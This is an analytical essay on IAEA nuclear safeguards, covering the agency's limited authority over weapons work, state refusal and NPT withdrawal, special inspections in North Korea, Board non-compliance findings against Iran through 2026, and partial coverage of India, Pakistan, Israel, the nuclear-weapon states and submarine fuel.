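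On the narrow view, the agency's authority does not extend to weapons work that involves no nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that a state has to declare nuclear material and related facilities, and a detonator is neither. A practical argument also supports this view, because most of the items in the 2011 annex have other uses. Iran said its oil industry wanted fast detonators for cutting equipment deep in boreholes, and the agency accepted that this was consistent with specialised industry practice. When there is no uranium to measure, inspectors have to judge what an engineer intended, and to do that they need the state to open its conventional arms factories.

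The agency has taken a wider view of what counts as evidence. In 2011 it stated that it looks for signs of weaponization in every state with a comprehensive agreement, as part of evaluating that state. A government that is testing implosion systems has a strong motive to hide uranium, so inspectors should consider those tests when they judge whether its declaration is complete.

Both views can be right, since evidence of weapons work can tell inspectors where to look even if the agreement gives them rights only over nuclear material. The difficulty comes when they find weapons work but no uranium, and the clearest example is the computer modelling of 2005 to 2009. The agency could report the modelling, but calculations are not undeclared nuclear material. The modelling might still break Iran's promise in Article II of the NPT not to manufacture nuclear weapons. FDD points out that the agency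 is not a party to that treaty, so other governments would have to make the accusation.

As in Iraq, a wider inquiry in Iran depended on authority from outside the safeguards agreement. The agency's investigation of the modelling looks like a step beyond its usual limits, but Security Council resolutions required Iran to answer questions about military dimensions at the time, and the agency got most of its access through the road-map that Iran had signed. After those resolutions ended and the road-map was complete, the agency built its next case on uranium particles.

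The requirement for a link to uranium determines when the agency can start asking questions, but has much less effect on how far the questions go after that. A few kilograms of natural uranium, used in neutron sources, were enough to bring implosion tests, detector housings and a planned cold test into a safeguards report. Inspectors did not confirm uranium at these sites until about 16 years after the work had stopped.

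In November 2025 the Board asked the IAEA to resume reporting on Security Council resolutions about Iran, as well as on the safeguards agreement. That could give the agency another basis for asking about weapons work, if its inspectors regain the access they lost in June 2025.

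## State consent, refusal and who enforces

Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed plants since June 2025, although its safeguards agreement is still in force. Inspectors need the government to issue visas, provide escorts and unlock doors, and it can refuse even after promising to do all of this.

### Where consent enters

A state has several chances to say no. Some refusals are lawful, while others break a promise it has already made.

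| Decision | If the state refuses |
| --- | --- |
| Join the NPT | It has no general duty to accept safeguards |
| Conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement | It breaks the treaty, but inspectors have no agreement to work under |
| Accept the Additional Protocol | It breaks no rule, and the agency does without the wider access |
| Approve each inspector | The agency proposes someone else; the Director General can take repeated refusals to the Board |
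| Admit a visit | It breaks its agreement, but the inspectors stay outside |
| Remain in the NPT | Its duties end three months after it gives notice |

States can also delay their safeguards agreements. The NPT allows 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring an agreement into force. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its agreement did not take effect until April 1992. A state can also seriously weaken inspections by using its right to object to inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Its agreement allowed this, but the agency protested that Iran was using the right to obstruct inspections.

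### Leaving the treaty

Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. The Council can't veto a withdrawal, but it can use the three months to threaten sanctions or negotiate.

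Comprehensive safeguards agreements last only as long as the state belongs to the treaty, so withdrawal ends inspections too. A government could build enrichment plants under inspection, with foreign help, and then withdraw and keep the plants and the material.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, wants the Council to close this gap in advance. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he proposes a standing resolution for any state that gives notice after the agency has found it in non-compliance. The Council would treat the notice as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to surrender whatever it had received under its safeguards agreement. Another resolution would require a non-compliant state to suspend enrichment and reprocessing temporarily if it did not cooperate fully.

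Automatic penalties are attractive because the Security Council's permanent members would commit themselves before they knew whose ally would be penalized, which is probably also why they haven't agreed to them. In resolution 1887 of September 2009, the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for NPT violations committed before it withdraws, and promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, but it did not make any penalty automatic.

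### How a special inspection works

Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153, the model agreement, lets the agency make a special inspection if it considers its information inadequate even after the state's explanations and routine inspections. The agency can also make one to check a special report, which a state must file after an unusual event such as a possible loss of material. During a special inspection, inspectors may make extra visits to places they already inspect or go to new ones.

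Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must then consult at once. The agency needs the state's agreement to see additional places or information. Either side can take a disagreement to arbitration, which could take months. But if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to grant it without waiting for the arbitrators. If the state still refuses, the Board can go to the Security Council.

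The IAEA can legally seek access to an undeclared site without relying on the Additional Protocol, but it cannot force the state to let inspectors in.

### North Korea

In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea listed about 90 grams of separated plutonium, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity. It said it had separated all of this in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and sent the samples for analysis.

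The analysts could date the work because plutonium-241, an isotope in reactor-made plutonium, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so each batch starts again from close to zero. After *t* years,

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

This gives about 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, not just in 1990. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that supposedly came from the same experiment. North Korea must have had more plutonium than it had declared, but the agency couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

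Inspectors could have answered that question by testing waste from the earlier work. The agency suspected that two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre held such waste, and on 9 February 1993 Hans Blix requested a special inspection of them. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. Later that month the Secretariat showed the Board American satellite images suggesting that someone had tried to disguise the sites, and the Board then called for access.

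On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and accused the agency of acting for the United States. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

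North Korea still didn't open the two sites. In spring 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The Board responded in June by cutting off most technical assistance, one of the few penalties it could impose itself, and North Korea resigned from the agency three days later.

A deal with the United States that October froze North Korea's known plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and put off the dispute over past plutonium. Inspectors monitored the freeze until December 2002, when North Korea expelled them after the deal broke down. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Board referred it to the Council again that February.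 The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor the shutdown of Yongbyon under another diplomatic agreement. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a second bomb the next month.

The agency did its technical job well in 1992, detecting North Korea's false declaration from traces of material far too small to matter for a bomb. The Board backed it within weeks. But China opposed the referral, the United States preferred to negotiate, and North Korea was willing to leave both the treaty and the agency. A better-drafted paragraph 77 probably would not have changed the outcome.

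### Why the agency rarely asks

Romania is the only country where the agency has carried out a special inspection. The new government asked for it in 1992, after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the agency found that the old regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The agency requested a special inspection in another country but was never able to carry it out.

The reluctance to make these requests reinforces itself, because they are so rare that each one sounds like an accusation. More frequent requests over small matters might have made the procedure seem ordinary, as Blix hoped. In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the agency has a less conspicuous way to visit undeclared places.

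The Board can also put pressure on a state without a special inspection. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria that the agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and Syria refused further access. The agency never requested a special inspection, but the Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011. The Board has also used the words "essential and urgent" directly in its resolutions on Iran.

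These examples suggest that fear of refusal is a better explanation than a defect in the procedure. If a state refuses a request, the Board must either escalate or back down, and if it escalates, the matter goes to the UN Security Council, which may do nothing.

### From a finding to the Security Council

Goldschmidt breaks the procedure in Article XII.C of the Statute into five steps:

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General.
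2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board makes a formal finding.
4. The Board calls on the state to put things right.
5. The Board reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The Statute does not define non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that it means a material breach serious enough to concern the Security Council. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement covers cases where the IAEA cannot rule out diversion. According to Carlson, the negotiators wrote it so that the Board could go to the Council even without a definitive finding of non-compliance.

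The Board has made or reported findings against six states. Votes in the table run for–against–abstaining.

| State | Board's decision | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | July 1991: non-compliance | The Council condemned the breach and strengthened inspections already under way |
| Romania | June 1992: past plutonium work reported to the Council for information | No penalty; the new government had disclosed it |
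| North Korea | April 1993: finding and referral, 28–2–4 | A request to reconsider withdrawal, then a deal with the United States |
| North Korea | February 2003: second referral, 31–0–2 | Nuclear sanctions only after the 2006 test |
| Libya | March 2004: finding and report, by consensus | The Council welcomed its cooperation |
| Iran | September 2005: finding, 22–1–12; February 2006: referral, 27–3–5 | Six Council resolutions by 2010, several with sanctions |
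| Syria | June 2011: finding and referral, 17–6–11 | No Council action |
| Iran | June 2025: finding, 19–3–11; September 2026: referral, 23–3–8 | Russia and China opposed the referral |

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, observes that no case up to then had followed the straightforward path set out in the Statute. The Board has no deadline for referring a case to the Security Council, and it has twice used the delay to bargain with Iran. In November 2003, Iran had just agreed to sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment, and the Board did not refer it despite a damning report. Iran was evidently willing to make concessions at the time to avoid referral.

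The Board also does not always find non-compliance when a state fails to report nuclear material or activities. South Korea told the agency in 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers and separated plutonium without reporting it. Egypt had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and experiments. In each case, the Board endorsed a chairman's summary instead of making a finding. Goldschmidt considers both cases non-compliance in effect, and thinks politics helped South Korea. He wants any special report on a state to count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General says otherwise.

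Findlay prefers to keep the Board's discretion, because any definition of non-compliance would be hard to apply in marginal cases. He also approves of the Secretariat's decision in 2003 that it no longer had to use the word "non-compliance". This leaves the political judgement to governments and the technical one to inspectors.

South Korea's case was not very marginal, though Findlay is right that no definition will settle the cases that are. The Board could have treated South Korea as it had just treated Libya, which it reported "for information purposes only" and praised for its cooperation in the same resolution. Instead, the Board made no finding, which gave Iran an argument about double standards that Iran has used ever since.

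### What Iran stopped in 2021

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol voluntarily under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018, restoring its sanctions. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021 under a law passed by its parliament. It could do this without leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice.

Inspectors in Iran lost access to undeclared places and to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Since then, the IAEA has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has.

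Iran also stopped following the rule, adopted after Iraq, that a state must submit a plant's design as soon as it decides to build. The agency says this rule is binding under the safeguards agreement and that Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities not to follow it. As a result, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan only shortly before the June 2025 war. The agency had planned an inspectors' visit for that month but cancelled it when the war began. A year later it still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

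### The finding and the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain undeclared material and activities, a dispute that went back to its past weapons work. In the same resolution it found under paragraph 19 that the agency could not verify there had been no diversion. It didn't refer Iran to the Security Council.

Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. War therefore caused the first break in inspections. Iran refused afterwards, suspending cooperation through a law of 2 July. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, replied that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

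On 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister signed an arrangement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The IAEA reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had missed, but not to the bombed ones.

Britain, France, Germany and the United States then put forward a resolution demanding precise information on the uranium stockpile "without delay". Radio Farda reported that the Board adopted it on 20 November by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran had warned that a resolution would harm cooperation, and it declared the Cairo arrangement terminated on the day of the vote.

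Inspectors probably lost less from the resolution than this suggests. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already called the arrangement void, and that the agency had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out.

### From a second war to the referral

In February 2026 the agency used satellite images to observe regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to check the contents, but Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, two days after Grossi had attended indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time.

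By June 2026, the IAEA had returned only to Bushehr, the power station on the Gulf coast. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The June 2025 strikes hit seven that had contained nuclear material, an unfinished reactor and, by Iran's account, the new plant at Isfahan. The other 13, including Bushehr's three units, were not hit, so damage from those strikes can't explain why most of them were closed to inspectors a year later.

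The Board passed another resolution on 10 June 2026, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) notes that American aircraft had struck Iran early that day. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war the following week. Grossi said inspections would go ahead and that he was working out the details, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but inspections went ahead only at Bushehr.

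On 9 September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, 15 months after the original finding. Russia, China and Niger again voted against. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* reports that the referral covered two disputes, one over old uranium traces at undeclared sites and the other over information about Iran's declared plants and stockpile that has been missing since the strikes.

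Support had grown from 19 votes to 23 in ten months, while the number of opponents stayed at three. Most of the change was from abstention to support. Some seats on the Board had changed hands since the earlier votes, so governments had not necessarily changed their minds.

### The November 2026 Board

Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September. In a report of 13 November, covered by Hürriyet Daily News, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. The agency can therefore no longer give its most basic assurance about a country whose declared stocks it used to check regularly, though it has not found that Iran diverted anything. Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards a return to normal inspections.

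The four Western governments pressed Iran at the Board on 19 November to let inspectors back into the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Their main argument had been the same in September, when the American ambassador said that "safeguards obligations are not optional". Iran is still a party to the NPT and hasn't given notice of withdrawal under Article X, and its safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it stop reporting during a war.

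Iran wrote to the agency in February that attacks and threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador told the Board in November that blaming Iran amounted to blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV. China and Russia joined Iran in asking for an end to the attacks and credible assurances against new ones before inspections fully resume. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that the three governments cited the Bushehr visits as evidence of good faith.

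On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. Shortly after the first strikes, he reminded the Board that General Conference resolutions call such attacks a violation of international law. But Iran wants the agency to condemn these particular attacks.

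Iran's case is strongest on safety and secrecy. Some of the plants are in ruins, and the fighting had not fully stopped when Grossi spoke to the Board. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports an American strike on an Iranian missile site the day before. A declaration of where the enriched uranium is now would also help anyone planning to bomb it, and the United States sits on the Board that receives the agency's reports.

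These concerns would justify special precautions, such as delayed visits to the ruins or tighter limits on who sees the locations, but not withholding all information about facilities that were never hit. Access to Bushehr is also a weak test of Iran's good faith, because the plant runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia and is one of the least sensitive places Iran could open. Iranian officials have said fuller inspections must be part of a wider diplomatic agreement, which suggests Iran is withholding access partly to bargain with it.

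### Who coerces

The agency itself has done almost none of the coercing in these cases. The Security Council has the strongest legal powers, but it can use them only if no permanent member casts a veto. Russia and China voted to refer Iran to the Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. They opposed the 2026 referral, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges Council action unlikely.

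The 2015 nuclear deal included a way around the Security Council veto. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. Six earlier resolutions came back into force the next month, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. The mechanism worked as intended, but it didn't get inspectors into the bombed plants.

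Governments also impose sanctions on their own, without waiting for the agency. The United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. Governments can also ease sanctions at their own discretion. Goldschmidt notes that Washington stopped applying a major sanctions law to Libya in April 2004, a month after the Board found Libya in non-compliance, because Libya was giving up its weapons programmes.

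Individual states have used force themselves. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and then in 2025 and 2026 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites together with the United States. Neither the Board nor the Security Council authorised the attacks on Iran, and the Board's June 2025 resolution only called on Iran to cooperate.

The timing still hurt the agency. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the finding seemed to mark the start of a serious escalation, and Iran answered the strikes partly by attacking the agency's leadership. The bombing began one day after the finding, but that doesn't show that the finding caused it, since Israel could hardly have planned such a campaign overnight. Even so, the agency can't control what governments do with its findings, and its lack of coercive power hasn't limited the force that states use in the same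 dispute.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants, which inspectors could never have done. As a result of the strikes, the agency also lost most of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. It had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched up to 60 per cent that it estimated Iran had on the day Israel attacked. In its June 2026 report, it could not say how much of that uranium was left or where it was.

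## States and materials that inspections do not fully cover

Iran is refusing access that it promised to give. Of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons, only North Korea ever made the same promise. The other eight, including Israel (which doesn't officially admit to having the weapons), have safeguards agreements that cover only part of their nuclear industries.

What the agency can conclude about a country depends largely on the type of agreement between them. The table shows the position at the end of 2025, except for the row on small quantities protocols, which is for June 2025. Most of the counts come from El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's latest Safeguards Statement. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains what each type of agreement covers.

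| Agreement | States | What it covers | What the agency may conclude | What escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | 138 | All nuclear material in peaceful activities, with wider information and access | For 75 states, all nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities; for 63, declared material did | Military uses other than weapons, such as submarine fuel |
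| Comprehensive, without a Protocol | 44 | The same material, with fewer ways to look for undeclared stocks | For 32 states, declared material stayed in peaceful activities | The same, and possibly undeclared material and plants |
| Small quantities protocol (these states also appear in the rows above) | 99 | The same material, with many procedures suspended | Under the revised text (86 states), the same as above; under the original text (13), nothing | Under the original text, small stocks that nobody has to report |
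| Item-specific | 3 | Listed material, plants and equipment | The listed items stayed in peaceful activities | Everything else, including weapons programmes |
| Voluntary-offer | 5 | Material in plants that the agency selects from the state's own list | That material stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows | Weapons programmes and most civil plants |
| None, though the NPT requires one | 3 | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

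The agency drew no conclusion for 11 of the 44 states without an Additional Protocol, because they still had the original text of the small quantities protocol. It also drew none for another state, evidently Iran. The agency could not reach a conclusion about Iran for 2025 because of unverified material there, according to a statement by four governments published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

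The agency reports that nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities" in both Norway and Pakistan, but the conclusion covers the whole country only in Norway's case. In Pakistan it is limited to the items on a list.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia among the countries without a comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024. These are poor states with little or no nuclear industry, so the agency loses little by having no agreement with them. The lack of a comprehensive agreement matters more in the states with item-specific and voluntary-offer agreements.

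### India, Pakistan and Israel

Item-specific agreements are older than the NPT. A country that sold a reactor wanted assurance that the buyer would not use it for weapons, so the two governments asked the agency to inspect that reactor and its fuel. The standard terms are in INFCIRC/66. Safeguards also follow the nuclear material produced by a plant covered by the agreement, so plutonium from an inspected reactor remains under safeguards if the buyer moves it to another building.

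In Israel, inspectors visit a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, which is widely believed to have produced the plutonium for Israel's weapons. In Pakistan, they visit the power reactors that China supplied but not the enrichment plant at Kahuta or the plutonium reactors at Khushab. None of this violates the NPT, because neither country has joined it. Even if inspectors accounted for all the nuclear material at the sites they visit, they would learn nothing about the weapons programmes.

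The rules for the listed items are in one respect stricter than those of a comprehensive agreement. The IAEA notes that the state may not use these items "to further any military purpose", while a comprehensive agreement allows some military uses, including submarine fuel.

India began with the same kind of arrangement. An IAEA fact sheet lists an agreement with Canada and India in force since September 1971. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from another Canadian-supplied reactor, CIRUS, which the agency did not inspect. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. From 1992 the group required any buyer outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to have comprehensive safeguards, which India couldn't accept without giving up its weapons.

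The United States offered India a way around this rule in a joint statement of 18 July 2005. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian plants to inspection. In return, it could buy reactors and fuel abroad. India cited this understanding when it asked the agency for a new agreement, according to the IAEA's *An Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (2008).

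Under its 2006 separation plan, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, on the civilian list. Four of the 14 were already under inspection and another two, supplied by Russia, were due to be, so the plan opened eight more to inspection. India left the remaining eight power reactors off the list, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. It also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civilian.

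India's safeguards agreement is meant to prevent it from ever withdrawing safeguarded material from civilian use, a firmer commitment than the five nuclear-weapon states have given. But the preamble also lets India take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies are interrupted, and lawyers have since disagreed about whether these could include ending inspections. The Board approved the agreement on 1 August 2008. On 6 September, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for comprehensive safeguards.

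Supporters of the deal could point to the eight additional reactors. Critics worried about the uranium India would no longer need to mine for them. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes a year and its civilian reactors use all of it. If it then imports 200 tonnes for those reactors, it can send 200 tonnes of its own uranium to military plants:

200 tonnes ÷ 10 tonnes = 20 significant quantities of natural uranium

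Inspectors would find nothing wrong, because every tonne of imported uranium would be where it should be. The critics are right that the deal made this possible. It's much harder to know how far India has taken advantage of it, since the evidence would be at plants that inspectors can't visit.

### What the five nuclear-weapon states offer

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has volunteered a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA decides which to inspect. In 2023 it selected ten across all five countries, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) also counts ten for 2024. Worldwide, inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 2025, according to El Balad. The five states have some of the largest nuclear industries but, on these figures, account for less than 1 per cent of the places inspected.

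The agency chooses so few plants because it would learn little from inspecting more. These states already have nuclear weapons and may lawfully make more, so finding plutonium missing from a French plant would not reveal a new nuclear-armed state. According to the IAEA, it may choose a plant because inspecting it would satisfy another agreement the state has made or give staff experience with new equipment. Checking material before a nuclear-weapon state ships it abroad can also save money if the agency would have to check it in the receiving country anyway.

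The five nuclear-weapon states can also withdraw material from safeguards if they follow the procedure in their agreements. The IAEA reported that France, Russia and Britain withdrew none in 2023, which implies that China, the United States or both did.

The American offer is the widest on paper, since it covers all nuclear facilities except those with direct significance for national security. The United States also accepted every measure in the Additional Protocol, but with an exclusion that lets it refuse access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. It alone decides when the exclusion applies. By contrast, a non-nuclear-weapon state can restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets, but must still let them resolve their question.

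Since 2019 the agency has been refining how it writes an inspection plan for each state, starting with the states that have its strongest assurance. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says the agency will consider later whether to use the new method in states with voluntary-offer or item-specific agreements.

### The demand for universal terms

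Non-nuclear-weapon states with large civil nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan, had a commercial reason to object to this inequality. Under the Additional Protocol, their companies would have to report more and admit inspectors to more places, while competitors in nuclear-weapon states might not. Between 1995 and 1997, as governments prepared and negotiated the text, these states demanded that the new measures apply to everyone.

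India and Pakistan refused to accept the full set of measures for checking that a state had declared all its nuclear material. Neither country had ever promised to declare all of it. China also refused, although it had joined the NPT in 1992.

The compromise is in the foreword to the model text. States with comprehensive agreements must accept all the measures if they sign a Protocol, while each nuclear-weapon state identifies the measures it thinks would help non-proliferation or make safeguards more efficient. Other states may negotiate Protocols containing the measures they are prepared to accept. Rosenthal and colleagues report that China and Russia accepted only the measures relevant to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. They conclude that the Board could not have approved the model without some such commitment from the five nuclear-weapon states.

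In June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with Protocols, including the five nuclear-weapon states and India. India's Protocol, in force since 2014, mostly covers export reporting, so the agreements in that total serve very different purposes. Pakistan and Israel have no Protocol.

### Small quantities protocols

More than half of the states with comprehensive agreements also have a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the agreement's procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. The agency therefore does not have to send inspectors to confirm that countries such as Samoa have no enrichment plants.

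The original 1974 text of the small quantities protocol exempted states from too much. A state could use it if it had no nuclear material in a facility and its total holdings stayed below certain limits, including 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is one significant quantity. The state did not have to send an initial report on its material, and the agency could not inspect to check whether the state was still below the limits.

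In 2005 the Board called the original small quantities protocol a weakness and approved a revised text, which restores the requirement for an initial report and the agency's right to make some inspections. A state that has or plans a nuclear facility cannot use the revised text. The Board could not impose the change, because each state had to agree to it. At the end of 2023, 21 states were still using the original text.

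Saudi Arabia had a small quantities protocol based on the original text while it was building a research reactor and planning a much larger nuclear program. That text let it put off most safeguards procedures until it was close to bringing fuel into the reactor. Saudi Arabia gave up the protocol in 2024.

For years the agency reported that declared material in these states had remained in peaceful activities, although the protocol excused them from making the initial declaration. In its statement for 2023, it announced that it would stop reporting this conclusion. According to the IAEA, six states amended or gave up the original text in 2024, compared with one in 2023. El Balad reports that four more did so in 2025, leaving 11 states with the original text.

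The timing suggests that withholding the conclusion worked better than the agency's earlier requests. Some governments may have been about to act anyway, and Saudi Arabia would have had to act before it could run its reactor. Still, the agency put pressure on states without a new power or a vote to punish them.

### Fuel for submarines

The NPT bans nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement therefore lets a non-nuclear-weapon state take material out of normal safeguards for a military use that doesn't involve explosives.

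The state must tell the agency what the military activity is and promise not to use the material in a weapon. The two then agree on when safeguards stop and resume, and the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. The agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and does not involve approving the activity or learning its secrets.

Suppose a submarine reactor contains 200 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent (the real figures are secret):

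200 kg × 0.93 ÷ 25 kg = 7.4 significant quantities

An American Virginia-class submarine runs for about 33 years without refuelling. When the kind of material in its fuel was on land and had not yet gone into a reactor, the IAEA aimed to detect a loss within one month.

No state has withdrawn material under paragraph 14, but Australia and Brazil plan to operate nuclear submarines. Under its AUKUS partnership with the United States and Britain, Australia is to buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own to a British-led design. Brazil is developing a submarine and its fuel. Brazil began talks with the agency on special procedures in 2022 and Australia did so in 2023. Both negotiations were still open in 2025, and neither country has a nuclear submarine as of 2026.

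The uranium in Australia's submarines would be far more attractive to a bomb-maker, but harder to get at. The reactors are to arrive as sealed, welded units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Inspectors could check that a unit was intact before it went into the submarine and after it came out. Australia also has an Additional Protocol, so inspectors can look for any secret plants it would need to turn the fuel into a weapon.

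Brazil plans to fuel its submarine with low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb. But the country already has enrichment plants and no Additional Protocol. Its safeguards agreement, shared with Argentina, provides for "special procedures" instead of lifting safeguards. The hard question is where these procedures should begin. If they apply only once the fuel is inside the submarine, inspectors can follow the uranium through most of the process. Starting them at the fuel factory would let Brazil protect its designs, but inspectors may lose track of the material at a stage where it would be easy to remove.

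China argues that AUKUS violates the NPT because nuclear-weapon states would transfer weapon-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. The treaty's text doesn't support this, since it bans the transfer of weapons and explosive devices but not of naval fuel. China's warning about the precedent is stronger, because other countries have also shown interest in naval reactors. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it intended to build them, and in November 2025 the United States backed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. If the agency accepts an arrangement from Australia, it will find it difficult to refuse the same arrangement to a country it trusts less.

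### Is unequal coverage a fair price?

The best case for unequal coverage is that no equal treaty was on offer. The five nuclear-weapon states would not let international inspectors into their weapons plants in 1968, and they still won't. A treaty without them would have lacked the governments with the most money, technology and influence over other countries. There is also a technical defence, which is that the agency's job is to detect new nuclear-armed states, so it makes sense to spend a limited budget on countries that might become one.

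But India made the inequality harder to defend by obtaining foreign reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. A government that had done both could reasonably doubt that it had gained anything by doing so.

Most states have continued to accept new inspections, which suggests that this unfairness has not badly damaged the system. Rosenthal and colleagues counted 85 non-nuclear-weapon states with an Additional Protocol in March 2009, a few months after India's exemption, and the number has since risen to 138.

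The holdouts are more worrying. In 2009 only six non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT with more than one nuclear facility had not adopted a Protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. By the end of 2023 Mexico had one in force, but the IAEA still listed the other five as having none in force. Egypt has long objected to taking on more obligations while Israel stays outside the treaty, and Brazil has tied its position to the nuclear-weapon states' progress on disarmament.

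These may not be their only reasons. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs, and probably still would even if every French and American plant were under inspection. But unequal coverage gives such governments an argument that many others find persuasive, and the agency probably has less access as a result in some of the countries where access would be most useful.

Unequal coverage was a reasonable concession to get the NPT started, but the exemption for India is much harder to justify. India offered inspections of civilian plants and received a benefit that other countries had been told they could get only by accepting comprehensive safeguards.

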